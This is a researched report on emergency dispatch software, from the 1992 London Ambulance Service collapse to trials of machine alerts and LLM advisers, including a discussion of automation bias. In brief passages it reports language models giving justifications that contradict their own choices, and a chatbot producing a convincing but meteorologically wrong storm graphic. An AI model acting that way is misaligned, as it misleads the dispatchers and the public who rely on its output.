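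People who had been waiting rang again. The service carried fewer patients on both days than the October average, but the repeat calls, together with duplicates that the software failed to recognise, made the days look exceptionally busy. Managers later blamed the failure partly on demand. The service had too few staff to answer the repeat calls, and the average wait for an answer peaked at about 10 minutes. The Independent reported that some ambulances took several hours to arrive. Angry patients met crews at the scene, and the crews' frustration may have led them to skip more buttons, making the records even worse.

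On the afternoon of 27 October the control room went back to a partly manual method. Staff still used the computer to take calls, look up addresses and send crews their orders, but they printed out each incident and contacted the nearest ambulance station to choose a vehicle. They could also clear up misunderstandings by radio again. With extra staff answering calls, this worked reasonably well for a week.

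Shortly after 02:00 on 4 November the system slowed and then locked up. Restarting the workstations did not help. Staff checked the voice recordings to make sure they had not lost any calls, then turned to paper, telephone and radio alone. The hour was quiet, so there was little disruption.

Newspapers and a trade union linked the October breakdown to deaths, with one figure as high as 20. The inquiry team replied that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not found the service to blame for a death in any of them. This doesn't rule out harm that no coroner examined, and the team accepted that the delays had caused distress.

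### Faulty software and faulty management

A software fault caused the crash on 4 November. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance went out, until none remained. The backup server should have taken over, but nobody had tested it with the printers that the service had added as a stopgap.

On 26 and 27 October, by contrast, the computers kept running and the software mostly did what its designers had intended. It had faults, including errors in choosing vehicles, slow screens and a failure to rank exception messages by importance. Of the 81 known problems still open on the morning of the 26th, the service had classed two as severe. But the South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry attributed most of the wrong allocations to missing or incorrect vehicle records rather than to the routine that chose the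 vehicle. The location system was about as reliable as any could be in a large city, but the design had no way of working with records that were sometimes wrong.

Managers had made that weakness far more dangerous. Consultants had advised allowing 19 months even if the ambulance service bought a ready-made system, and longer for a new one. The service ordered a new one in 1991 and insisted on having it by 8 January 1992. It chose a bid of £937,463, about £700,000 below the next one. The chosen bid included only £35,000 for the dispatch software, and the small company that wrote the software had never built a dispatch system. Nobody with experience of such a project managed it full time. A reference raised doubts about whether the company could deliver on time, but the service's board never saw it.

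Management also failed to have the system tested properly. According to Hansard (1992), the developers tested the parts of the system on dummy data. They never tested the parts together under a full load, and there is no evidence that they tested with a realistic number of lost messages and wrong positions. Nine months of partial use had already shown that these errors were common.

Many staff had trained long before they used the system and had forgotten part of what they learned, and the software had kept changing. Control room staff and crews trained separately, so neither group had a good understanding of how its mistakes affected the other. Managers had expected the software to end local habits, such as letting a station choose which ambulance to send. Crews kept these habits, and each time they departed from the software's proposal, the system produced another exception message.

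Managers accused crews of deliberately misusing the system. The inquiry team found only circumstantial evidence of this and thought it was at most one cause among many. The company that supplied the location equipment said it had met no more resistance in London than elsewhere.

For any new system, the team recommended giving allocators reliable vehicle records first and leaving the choice of ambulance to them. The software could later suggest which ambulance to send. The team would let call takers send a suggested ambulance only once everyone had full confidence in the suggestions, and only if the ambulance was close, for example within 10 minutes. The team expected the whole process to take up to four years.

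## What language models add and where they fail

The systems described so far need their facts in fixed fields, such as "people on a roof: yes". Someone has to enter what the caller says into those fields, and any detail without a field is lost. A large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can work from the caller's own sentences, or from speech if transcription software is added. It can also search plans and past reports for relevant passages and write a recommendation based on them.

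The model wrote that recommendation one word at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same report can produce different advice on a second try. A dispatcher could trace the county's second boat back to rule 4 and a wind reading, but a language model's recommendation has no such chain of rules to trace, because the model calculates each word's likelihood from billions of fitted numbers.

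A language model can respond to situations that nobody foresaw. Given the message "30 residents, ground floor, water coming in", it will very probably treat the case as urgent, although none of the flood rules covered it.

### From a phone call to cited advice

Most designs for emergency work use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model writes its answer from passages the software looks up first. *Crash Narrative-Guided Countermeasure Recommendation Using Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on dangerous road junctions, divides the method into retrieve, augment and generate stages. The same stages would work for the flooded county.

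Suppose the care home's night manager rings again at 02:22. Water has reached the sockets, the lift has stopped, and 13 of the 30 residents can't walk. The software transcribes the call and converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then looks for the county documents with the closest lists. The road-safety system fetches more candidates than it needs, has a second model compare each one directly with the query, and ranks them by combining the second model's score with the original similarity score.

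Two passages rank highest. Under Section 4.2 of the flood plan, crews should move care-home residents upstairs if the upper floor will stay dry, and otherwise take them out by boat. A report on an earlier flood records that a boat carried four seated passengers or one stretcher and a round trip took 20 minutes.

The software adds both passages to the transcript and instructs the model to answer from them and cite them. The model recommends moving the residents upstairs if that floor will stay dry (plan, 4.2), because one boat would need 18 trips and six hours to take everyone out (flood report). The dispatcher can check these figures. The 13 residents on stretchers need one trip each, the other 17 need five in total, and 18 trips of 20 minutes take six hours.

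### Four ways for an error to get in

The transcription software might write "thirty" for "thirteen". The model would then calculate 30 trips and ten hours, and its advice would be wrong even though every step after the transcription was correct. Nothing would look odd, because the home does have 30 residents.

Retrieval can fail by finding a passage that is similar in meaning but written for a different situation. For example, a search for the fire plan for another residential building could return a care home's plan, because both mention residents, stairs and lifts, but the care home's instruction to get everyone out may be wrong for the other building. *EpiPlanAgent* (2025), a system that drafts responses to disease outbreaks, avoids this problem by storing its plans by type of epidemic and retrieving them by exact match. But a language model identifies the type, so if it makes a mistake,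 the system retrieves an entire plan for the wrong type of epidemic.

The model can still reason badly when given the right passages. For example, Section 4.2 may assume a working lift when the manager has just reported that the lift has stopped. Thirteen people would then have to be carried up the stairs, which takes a crew. The model may cite the section without connecting it to the manager's report.

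Finally, a language model can drop an important condition when it rewords a source. It might shorten "move residents upstairs if the upper floor will stay dry" to "move residents upstairs" and still give a genuine citation. The dispatcher can use the citation to check the original, but only if there is time. Developers still value citations, and *Verifiable Disaster Storylines and Causal Knowledge Graphs* (2026) builds them into accounts of whole disasters.

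These errors add up. If each of the four steps were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right only 81% of the time.

### DispatchMAS: a simulated dispatcher and a simulated caller

In *DispatchMAS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one language model play a 911 caller and another play the dispatcher. They wrote a taxonomy of 32 chief complaints, drawn mainly from the US national curriculum for medical dispatchers, with the usual symptoms and instructions for each. They also defined six kinds of caller, including the patient, a bystander and someone who speaks little of the dispatcher's language, and divided the call into six phases from intake to closure. They based the patients on hospital records and the callers' manner of speaking on five real 911 transcripts.

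After every turn, a classifier reads the conversation and assigns one of the 32 complaints, or "Lack of Information" if it is too early to tell. The software then retrieves the instructions for that complaint and adds them to the dispatcher model's prompt. The dispatcher model can also contact the police or fire service, which in this study were language models too.

Four physicians judged how the dispatcher model handled 100 simulated calls. They found that it contacted the right other services in 94% of the calls, told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%, and gave advice in 91%. They mostly rated its questions as relevant, but gave the number of questions a middling score in 37% of the calls. On the 20 calls that all four judged, their agreement was substantial by a standard measure. However, the physicians' ratings differed significantly on whether the model had contacted the right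 services, the basis for the 94% figure.

These scores are good, but the test was fairly easy. The caller and dispatcher models drew on the same knowledge base, so the simulated callers may have described their symptoms much as the taxonomy lists them, which real callers don't do. The calls were text, so the study didn't test transcription, and the reported response times are based on utterance counts rather than measured time. No human dispatcher handled the same calls for comparison. One group of scores is called "dispatch effectiveness", but the study didn't ask the physicians whether the model sent the right vehicle.

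Li and colleagues also found "question overload" and "premature misclassification" among the failures. Experts described the second habit in human dispatchers too. Li and colleagues propose using the system for training and for testing protocols, and later for live decision support. The results concern routine medical calls and models that are now at least a year old.

### Can a language model rank cases by urgency?

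A dispatcher with thirty open calls needs to rank them, and one way is to have a language model compare the calls two at a time. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistent such comparisons are, though not on ambulance dispatch data. Three of its four data sets cover single adults, families and young people seeking help with homelessness in St. Louis, and the fourth covers emergency-department patients in Boston.

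A model can contradict itself by placing A before B, B before C, and C before A. No ranking can satisfy all three judgements, so the rank that each person gets depends on how the software happens to break the circle. Pokharel and colleagues counted these circles and used an old measure from statistics:

coefficient of consistency = 1 − (circles found ÷ most circles possible)

A perfectly consistent judge scores 1, and someone who decides each comparison in a long list by coin toss scores about 0. On 500 emergency patients, the three models scored between 0.82 and 0.90, so roughly 2.5% to 4.5% of all groups of three patients formed a circle (A ranked over B, B over C, and C over A), compared with 25% for coin tosses. On the homelessness data, the scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.93.

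They also ran the procedure twice and compared the two rankings. For the emergency patients, about 5% of pairs switched order between runs, whichever model did the judging. Part of this came from the procedure, because each run compared a different random 40% of the pairs. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the model with the fewest circles often doesn't have the most stable ranking, so a buyer should measure both. This seems right, but they go too far in naming a most and a least stable model for the emergency patients, because the scores differ by only about 0.002.

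The three models were small and are long outdated, so their scores don't show how consistent a current model would be. The test is more useful than the scores, because a dispatch centre could run it before signing a contract. It would have a model make all 435 comparisons among 30 past calls, then count how often the choices form a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A). Collecting more comparisons won't help if there are many circles, but it probably will if there are few and the ranking still changes between runs.

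A good result would still not show that the ranking is right. Pokharel and colleagues point out that their measures can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. For example, a model that always ranked callers with poor English last would score 1.

### What current models do with a wildfire

Evidence on large incidents is scarcer. *AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In one task, the models used 300 days from US incident reports to forecast how many people would be working on a wildfire the next day. The paper measured error as the difference between the forecast and the reported number, as a share of that fire's average staffing.

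| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Repeat today's number | 14.6% |
| Statistical model trained on past fires | 14.4% |
| Language models, today's report only | 15.7% to 19.3% |
| Language models, with similar past fire-days | 17.0% to 24.8% |

No language model beat the rule of repeating today's staffing number. Showing the models up to six similar past days made five of the six models worse, three of them clearly. Two models mostly applied the median staffing change from those past days to today's number, and one did so on 284 of the 300 days. Most of the added error disappeared when Zhao and colleagues also matched the past days on recent staffing changes and fire growth. The models are therefore only part of the problem, since the results also depend on how well the past cases match the current one, as they do in case-based reasoning.

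The comparison is a bit unfair as a test of the models. Zhao and colleagues gave them no worked examples and did not have them reason at length, and no human expert did the same task. Staffing also changes little on most days, so today's number is hard to beat on average. But a rule that never recommends a change does not help a commander on the day the fire turns. The target was the number of people commanders had, which may not be the number they needed.

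The same models did far better at looking things up. Zhao and colleagues asked them 156 questions about a database of 2.3 million fires. No model answered more than 16% correctly from memory, but all six answered at least 88% correctly when they had a tool for querying the database.

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested longer plans, in which models had to choose and connect software tools for jobs such as predicting flood depth. Accuracy fell sharply once a plan needed more than two steps, and a leading cause was choosing a similar-looking but unsuitable tool. Several of the models have since been replaced, so their scores matter less than where the plans failed. Neither study had a model assign crews to calls.

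### Leaving the arithmetic to an optimiser

If a language model is better at looking things up than at forecasting, it makes sense to leave the calculations to other software. *COOPA* (2026), a system for general planning problems, uses a language model to choose a suitable type of optimiser and pass the problem to it, with instructions not to do the calculations itself. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of drone dispatch, recommends a similar split, in which conventional solvers produce the plan or check that it is feasible, while the language model suggests repairs and explains why a plan failed.

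In the flood, the language model would read the four calls and fill in the table of boats and travel times. An optimiser would then find the plan with a total wait of 57 minutes. This prevents errors in choosing the plan, but the model can still make errors in the table. If it overlooks a caller's remark that the ford road is blocked, the optimiser will choose a plan as if the road were open.

Other designs connect the model to a knowledge graph, a store of facts and the links between them. *DisasterLex* (2026) uses a graph built by experts to match the terms in an analyst's question to the right disaster data. Its developers rule out using it for evacuation orders or for decisions made without a person, and warn that errors could cause deaths if its output were fed straight into automated dispatch. Speed is another problem. *MAFIG* (2026) argues that the most capable models, which run in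 remote data centres, respond too slowly for emergencies in scheduling systems, and it uses small local models instead.

Language models have hardly reached daily use, at least in the related field of road traffic. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 127 reports, of which 97 described tests on stored data or in simulation, one described a live pilot, and none described sustained routine operation. The review also lists checks for a proposed incident response on its way to the incident commander. A person or system other than the model should look for missing critical facts, confirm that the response follows procedure and that the resources exist, and obtain explicit approval.

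### The storm graphic in Alabama

None of those checks applies when an official uses a chatbot through a personal account. In 2026, after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, a county emergency manager used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the Alabama coast. He published it, but it was meteorologically wrong. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, heard about the graphic from a meteorologist and described it to the news site Grist.

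Myers explained that the manager wanted people to pay attention to the risk in his county, and the chatbot made the graphic he wanted. The trouble is that a chatbot can produce a convincing picture of a danger whether or not any forecast supports it. An expert noticed the mistake, but only after the graphic was public. The story is second-hand and doesn't establish that anybody acted on the graphic.

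Grist reports that most emergency management agencies forbid their staff to use generative AI. The experts it interviewed believed that many staff use it anyway, on personal or free accounts, though nobody has counted them. A ban may make matters worse, because an agency can't review work that its staff have reason to hide.

Jeannette Sutton, who researches disaster alerts, gave an AI product a county's real flood warning, which named neither the sender nor the place. Within seconds it produced a clearer version that left blanks for the missing details instead of inventing them. Sutton thought the new version was far better, and it was, though the company had trained its model on her research. But it left out that the shelter could take RVs, which would matter to a family living in one.

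### Weighing the advantages against the errors

A language model could help a great deal with language barriers, a known weak point of scripted questioning. California already has a chatbot that offers wildfire information in 70 languages. But a dispatcher who needs a translation can't check whether it is right. Summaries are also hard to check, because when thirty calls are open, nobody has time to read every transcript and notice what a summary left out.

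A language model's advantage over written rules is greatest in unusual situations, where fabrication is also hardest to catch. If no plan covers the situation, the software has nothing good to retrieve, but the model can still write a confident answer. *ChEmREF* (2025), a test of advice on chemical incidents, gives 330 feet as an example of a safe evacuation distance for a leak of anhydrous ammonia. An answer that said 33 feet would read just as well. *ChEmREF* has another language model mark each answer as incorrect, partially correct or perfect, so an answer that gets only the distance wrong might earn half marks. Where an official table exists, it is safer for the software to copy the number from it.

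A model should sometimes decline to advise and pass the case to a person. *DiscernBench* (2026) tests this with 2,400 cases based on real incident reports, some from emergency management. In each case, a model under institutional pressure has to choose whether to cooperate, refuse or escalate.

Even newer models give unstable answers. When Zhao and colleagues reworded their questions about fire danger, the models' ranking changed. In a control room, two dispatchers who typed the same facts in different words might get recommendations for different vehicles, the inconsistency that scripted questions were meant to prevent.

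Language models' explanations are less helpful than they seem. Pokharel and colleagues found that their models occasionally named one person as the priority and then gave reasons for choosing the other. The researchers used a second language model to decide which answer to count. Asking for a short justification had made the decisions more consistent, so an explanation can be worth requesting even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Larger models may contradict themselves less often, but an explanation that agrees with the decision may still have played no part in producing it.

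A dispatcher who doubts the advice about the care home will therefore learn little by asking the model for its reasons. The dispatcher would do better to read section 4.2 and ring the night manager to ask how many residents can't walk.

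## What trials found when dispatchers received machine alerts

Most of the systems described so far have been tested only on stored records or simulated calls. In a randomised trial, working dispatchers get the software's advice on calls chosen at random, so a consistent difference between calls with and without the advice is probably due to the advice. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched six databases up to August 2026 and found only two such trials, one from Copenhagen and one from Sweden. Both concern routine medical calls. The search excluded conference papers and preprints, so it may have missed a very recent trial.

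### The Copenhagen trial of cardiac-arrest alerts

Copenhagen's dispatchers, most of them nurses, take about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Fewer than 1% concern a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers used to miss about a quarter of those. In 2018 the city's emergency service began testing a model that transcribed each call and calculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. When the probability passed a threshold, the software could show a prominent alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

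*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The model flagged 5,847 of the 169,049 calls it processed. The researchers randomly assigned 5,242 of these flagged calls to have the alert shown or suppressed. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once. After excluding false alerts, repeat calls and calls in which someone had already started cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the researchers compared 654 cardiac arrests.

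Dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests with a visible alert (93.1%) and 304 of the 336 without one (90.5%). The P value was 0.15, which means that a gap at least this large would turn up in about 15% of such trials even if the alerts did nothing. The paper gives no interval for the difference, but the counts imply a 95% range from about 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better. The alerts may therefore have helped a little or not at all. (One table prints 93.7% for the alert group, which is 296 out of 316 rather than 318.)

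Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the gap between the model and dispatchers in their earlier study of recorded calls. The trial could hardly have found a difference that large, because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests, and perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The rate was this high because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, which dispatchers also tended to recognise. Across all the calls that the model processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests.

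The alerts didn't make dispatchers faster either. On average they recognised a cardiac arrest after 1.72 minutes with an alert and 1.70 minutes without. They took 20 seconds to recognise it after an alert they could see, and 22 seconds after one that was hidden from them. They gave CPR instructions in 64.8% of the calls with alerts and 61.9% of those without, another difference that chance could explain.

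On its own, the model identified more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did but also raised more false alarms. It flagged 85.0% of cardiac arrests (sensitivity), compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. It did not flag 97.4% of other calls (specificity), compared with 99.6% for dispatchers.

Across both groups, dispatchers missed 54 arrests that the model had flagged. Following every alert would have caught them all, but at the rate of about 28 more full cardiac-arrest responses for each extra arrest, or 1,519 in total. Blomberg and colleagues present this as a 2.7% rise in ambulances sent with lights and sirens, but each full response also takes a vehicle with a doctor, and the percentage doesn't show the added demand for those vehicles.

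Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, report that the city put the system into service in autumn 2020. The trial paper was not published until January 2021.

### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false alerts

Because arrests are so rare, only 17.8% of the Copenhagen model's alerts were right, even though it flagged fewer than 3% of the calls without an arrest. Suppose a centre receives 10,000 calls, of which 100 concern an arrest, and uses a model with 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The model flags 85 of the 100 arrests and 3% of the other 9,900 calls, which is 297. Of its 382 alerts, 85 are right, or 22%. Like the levee sensor's alarm, an alert is strong evidence, but the probability before the alert is much lower here.

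| | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85 | 297 | 22% |
| Sensitivity raised to 95% | 95 | 297 | 24% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 85 | 99 | 46% |
| Original model, 300 arrests in 10,000 calls | 255 | 291 | 47% |

Removing two-thirds of the false alerts would double the chance that an alert is correct, while finding ten more arrests would barely change it. A higher threshold would remove some false alerts immediately, but the model would then miss more arrests. According to Zicari and colleagues, Copenhagen's designers favoured sensitivity because they judged a missed arrest to be much worse than a needless response. They did limit false alerts by making the model ignore background noise. This also removed a useful clue, the gasping that often accompanies an arrest, but passing buses and scraping chairs had made similar sounds.

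The same arithmetic applies to newer models. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, trained a model on Norwegian emergency calls and patients' medical histories, and reported 81.0% sensitivity and 79.6% specificity. Strokes made up 684 of their 2,980 calls, so a little over half of the model's alerts were right. If strokes made up 1% of calls, which is closer to their share on an ordinary day, about 4% of alerts would be right. The researchers had not yet adjusted the model's alert threshold for use in a dispatch centre, and no dispatcher had used it.

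### The Swedish trial of risk scores

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested advice on a different decision, the dispatcher's choice of who gets an ambulance when one becomes free and two or more patients are waiting. The trial ran at two Swedish centres, starting in Uppsala in February 2021 and in Västmanland in June 2024, and ended in December 2024. It included only adults whom a nurse had rated low priority, which limited the danger from bad advice. These patients also bear most of the shortages, because the centres usually hold an ambulance back for urgent calls.

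The model was based on risk scores that Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues had tested on patient records in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (2019). It used the patient's age, the answers to the nurse's questions and the words in the nurse's notes. From these it estimated the chances of abnormal findings when the crew arrived, urgent transport, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission or death. It combined the four estimates into one score, with the most weight on abnormal findings.

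The dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest score. The mark was red if the model's confidence was high and orange otherwise. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses and sent the ambulance.

The researchers judged the choices using each patient's National Early Warning Score, a standard measure of how ill someone is, calculated from the first vital signs staff recorded. They counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or if the scores were tied. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with the model's advice and 62.5% without it, a difference of about one case in 17. Choosing at random would have been correct in 55.7% of cases, so telephone triage was only modestly better than chance in either group.

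The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times higher with the advice (95% interval 1.00 to 1.63, where 1.00 means no effect). Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that this result is fragile. They filled in missing vital signs with a partly random procedure, and changing its starting number can change whether the result is statistically significant. They also stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Of the 350 comparisons the researchers discarded for breaking the protocol, 200 had first been assigned to the group without advice, so some dispatchers may have repeated a comparison when no advice appeared. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high, but have only "some concerns" about the Copenhagen trial.

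The evidence that the advice changed what dispatchers did is much stronger. They sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score in 80.9% of cases when they could see the scores, and in 54.0% when they couldn't.

### Why dispatchers passed over correct alerts

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that Copenhagen's dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, write that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted on the system's alert". This is too strong, because dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests for which they saw an alert. They missed the other 22, but may not have ignored the alert in every case. Zicari and colleagues describe a protocol in which dispatchers who saw an alert asked again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Callers often mistake gasping for breathing, so a dispatcher could follow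 the protocol and still miss the arrest.

Dispatchers' own experience also gave them little reason to trust the alerts. Copenhagen had about 65 dispatchers, so each saw an average of about 40 alerts over the 16 months, of which about 33 were false. Most of the correct alerts were for arrests that the dispatcher would probably have recognised anyway. Only 22 were for arrests that dispatchers never recognised, about one for every three dispatchers, so few can have learned from experience that the model sometimes detected arrests they had missed. Their training consisted of hour-long sessions at four staff meetings and a pilot month, and Blomberg and colleagues later wrote that they should have provided more.

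Amann and colleagues emphasise that the alert came without a reason or a level of confidence. A dispatcher who disagreed with it could only obey or dismiss it, and remained responsible either way. They suggest highlighting the words that triggered the alert, such as a caller's mention of blue lips. The highlighted words might remind a dispatcher of something said a minute earlier, but they take time to read. Amann and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations made people no more likely to follow a model and worse at spotting its mistakes. Two of the Copenhagen trial's researchers helped write both this analysis and the one by Zicari and colleagues, so neither is a fully independent view of why the alerts failed.

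The Swedish trial suggests that showing confidence may not help. If dispatchers had always followed the advice, they would have chosen correctly in 78.5% of the cases marked in red and 67.4% of those marked in orange. But they followed the red recommendations 81.7% of the time and the orange ones 80.3%. They either didn't notice the colour or didn't know what it meant. Spangler and colleagues estimate that following every recommendation would have raised correct choices from 68.3% to 72.2%.

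The Swedish advice may also have had more influence because it was easier to act on, though neither trial tested this. Swedish dispatchers asked for the score when they had to choose between patients, one of whom would get the ambulance whatever they decided. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted a conversation, and following it took two vehicles away from other patients. Pressing dispatchers to comply more often would be risky, because people also accept wrong advice.

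### From model accuracy to survival

The trials had different results for each of four outcomes that reports about AI in dispatch often combine: how accurate the model is, whether dispatchers make better decisions with it, whether help comes sooner, and whether more patients survive.

| | Copenhagen | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | Flagged 85.0% of arrests; dispatchers recognised 77.5% | Following all advice would have given 72.2% correct choices |
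| Dispatchers' decisions | Recognised 93.1% of flagged arrests with alerts, 90.5% without | Chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with advice, 62.5% without |
| Speed | Recognised arrests after 1.72 minutes with alerts, 1.70 without | Sent the ambulance after 96 seconds with advice, 202 without |
| Survival | Not an outcome of the trial | Not compared separately |

The Swedish times are medians, counted from when the dispatcher pressed the button. Spangler and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. Over the whole wait for an ambulance to be assigned, the times differed by only three minutes, at 29 minutes against 32.

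Later studies of cardiac-arrest detection have mainly confirmed the software's accuracy. Lee and colleagues summarise two that looked back at calls after the software had gone into use. In Byrsell and others, the model flagged 86% of arrests and took a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. In 2023, Blomberg and others found that the model detected 84.5% of arrests, but only 17.1% of its alerts were correct. It often missed arrests when the caller described misleading symptoms, reported normal breathing or had trouble with the language, which are also difficult calls for dispatchers. Neither study compared dispatchers who received alerts with those who did not.

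A model can be more accurate than people overall and still underestimate urgency more often. Lee and colleagues describe a model by Wang and others that assigned the right level of urgency to 60.8% of patients, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. But the model ranked 8.1% of patients too low, compared with 6.7% for the specialists. It was more accurate overall because it ranked fewer patients too high, which saves ambulances but doesn't help the patients it ranked too low.

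Survival is much harder to study. According to Zicari and colleagues, fewer than 10% of patients generally survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, and the chance falls by about 10% with every minute without resuscitation. An alert can therefore save a life only if the dispatcher believes it and gives instructions sooner, and the caller can carry them out. If alerts helped dispatchers recognise three more arrests in every 100, and prompt CPR raised those patients' chance of survival by 10 percentage points, overall survival would rise by 0.3 points, from 10% to 10.3%. A trial would need about 160,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, and Copenhagen has roughly 1,000 arrests a year.

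### What carries over to a disaster

Neither trial took place in a disaster. The Swedish one came closer because ambulances were in short supply, but a typical case involved only two patients, neither of them urgent. Dispatchers also left out cases in which the patients' locations or conditions at the scene affected the choice. In the county's flood, nearly every choice depends on those facts, so a risk score that might help rank two patients on dry streets couldn't determine which boat to send to the ford.

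If a heatwave tripled the number of arrests to 300 in 10,000 calls and the model stayed as accurate, 47% of alerts would also be right, instead of 22%. Dispatchers would have better reason to believe each alert, but they would get 546 alerts instead of 382, at a time when few vehicles were free. They might need a higher threshold than on an ordinary day, and the Copenhagen trial tested only one threshold. In a flood, callers might talk mostly about the water and hardly mention the patient's breathing, a distribution shift that could make the model miss more arrests.

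The Copenhagen system also failed to process about a quarter of the calls during the trial, because its servers were too small even for ordinary traffic. A disaster would bring far more calls at once. A centre could run an exercise to test whether its servers keep up with thirty simultaneous calls and whether dispatchers still look at the alerts, though this could not measure survival.

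## Why people accept wrong recommendations under pressure

Copenhagen's dispatchers sometimes missed cardiac arrests that the software had correctly flagged. People can also follow software when it is wrong, and the four flood rules could lead a dispatcher to do this in two ways.

If a dispatcher follows the software's rules and sends Boats 1 and 2 to the mill, only distant Boat 3 is left for the care home and the car. Psychologists call acting on wrong advice like this a commission error. The rules recommend nothing for the care home, so a dispatcher who works down the software's list and never returns to that call makes an omission error, missing a problem because the software did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) treats both errors as forms of automation bias.

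Accepting advice unchecked is sometimes reasonable. If checking a recommendation takes 20 seconds, checking thirty in a row takes ten minutes, and the last caller waits all that time. Accepting advice unchecked becomes over-trust when the software is wrong too often to justify the time saved.

### Radiologists and a pretend AI

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment on commission errors in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category on the standard scale for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

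| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist correctly rated about two of the 12 images that came with wrong suggestions, and a very experienced one correctly rated five or six. When the suggestions were right, the three experience groups did almost equally well. A manager who saw only the results for right suggestions could not have told which staff would catch the software's mistakes.

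These figures don't measure the danger in ordinary screening, because nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than with products in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. They also compare how radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, without comparing either to unaided reading, so part of the gap may exist because right suggestions helped, not because wrong ones misled.

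An eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews measured omission errors among ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service, who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% working alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is large. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, note reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine calls a case normal. The nearest equivalent in a dispatch centre is a low-priority code.

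### Physicians given planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

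Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

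Only half of the cases contained an error, so the effect in those cases was probably larger than the average. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the flawed recommendations reduced performance by about 28 points each.

The trial doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without AI, because every group had access to it. Some of the 14 points may reflect help that the physicians given flawed advice didn't receive. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that addresses this question. Wrong recommendations reduced their accuracy to significantly below the baseline, while correct ones made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

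### The robot that had already got lost

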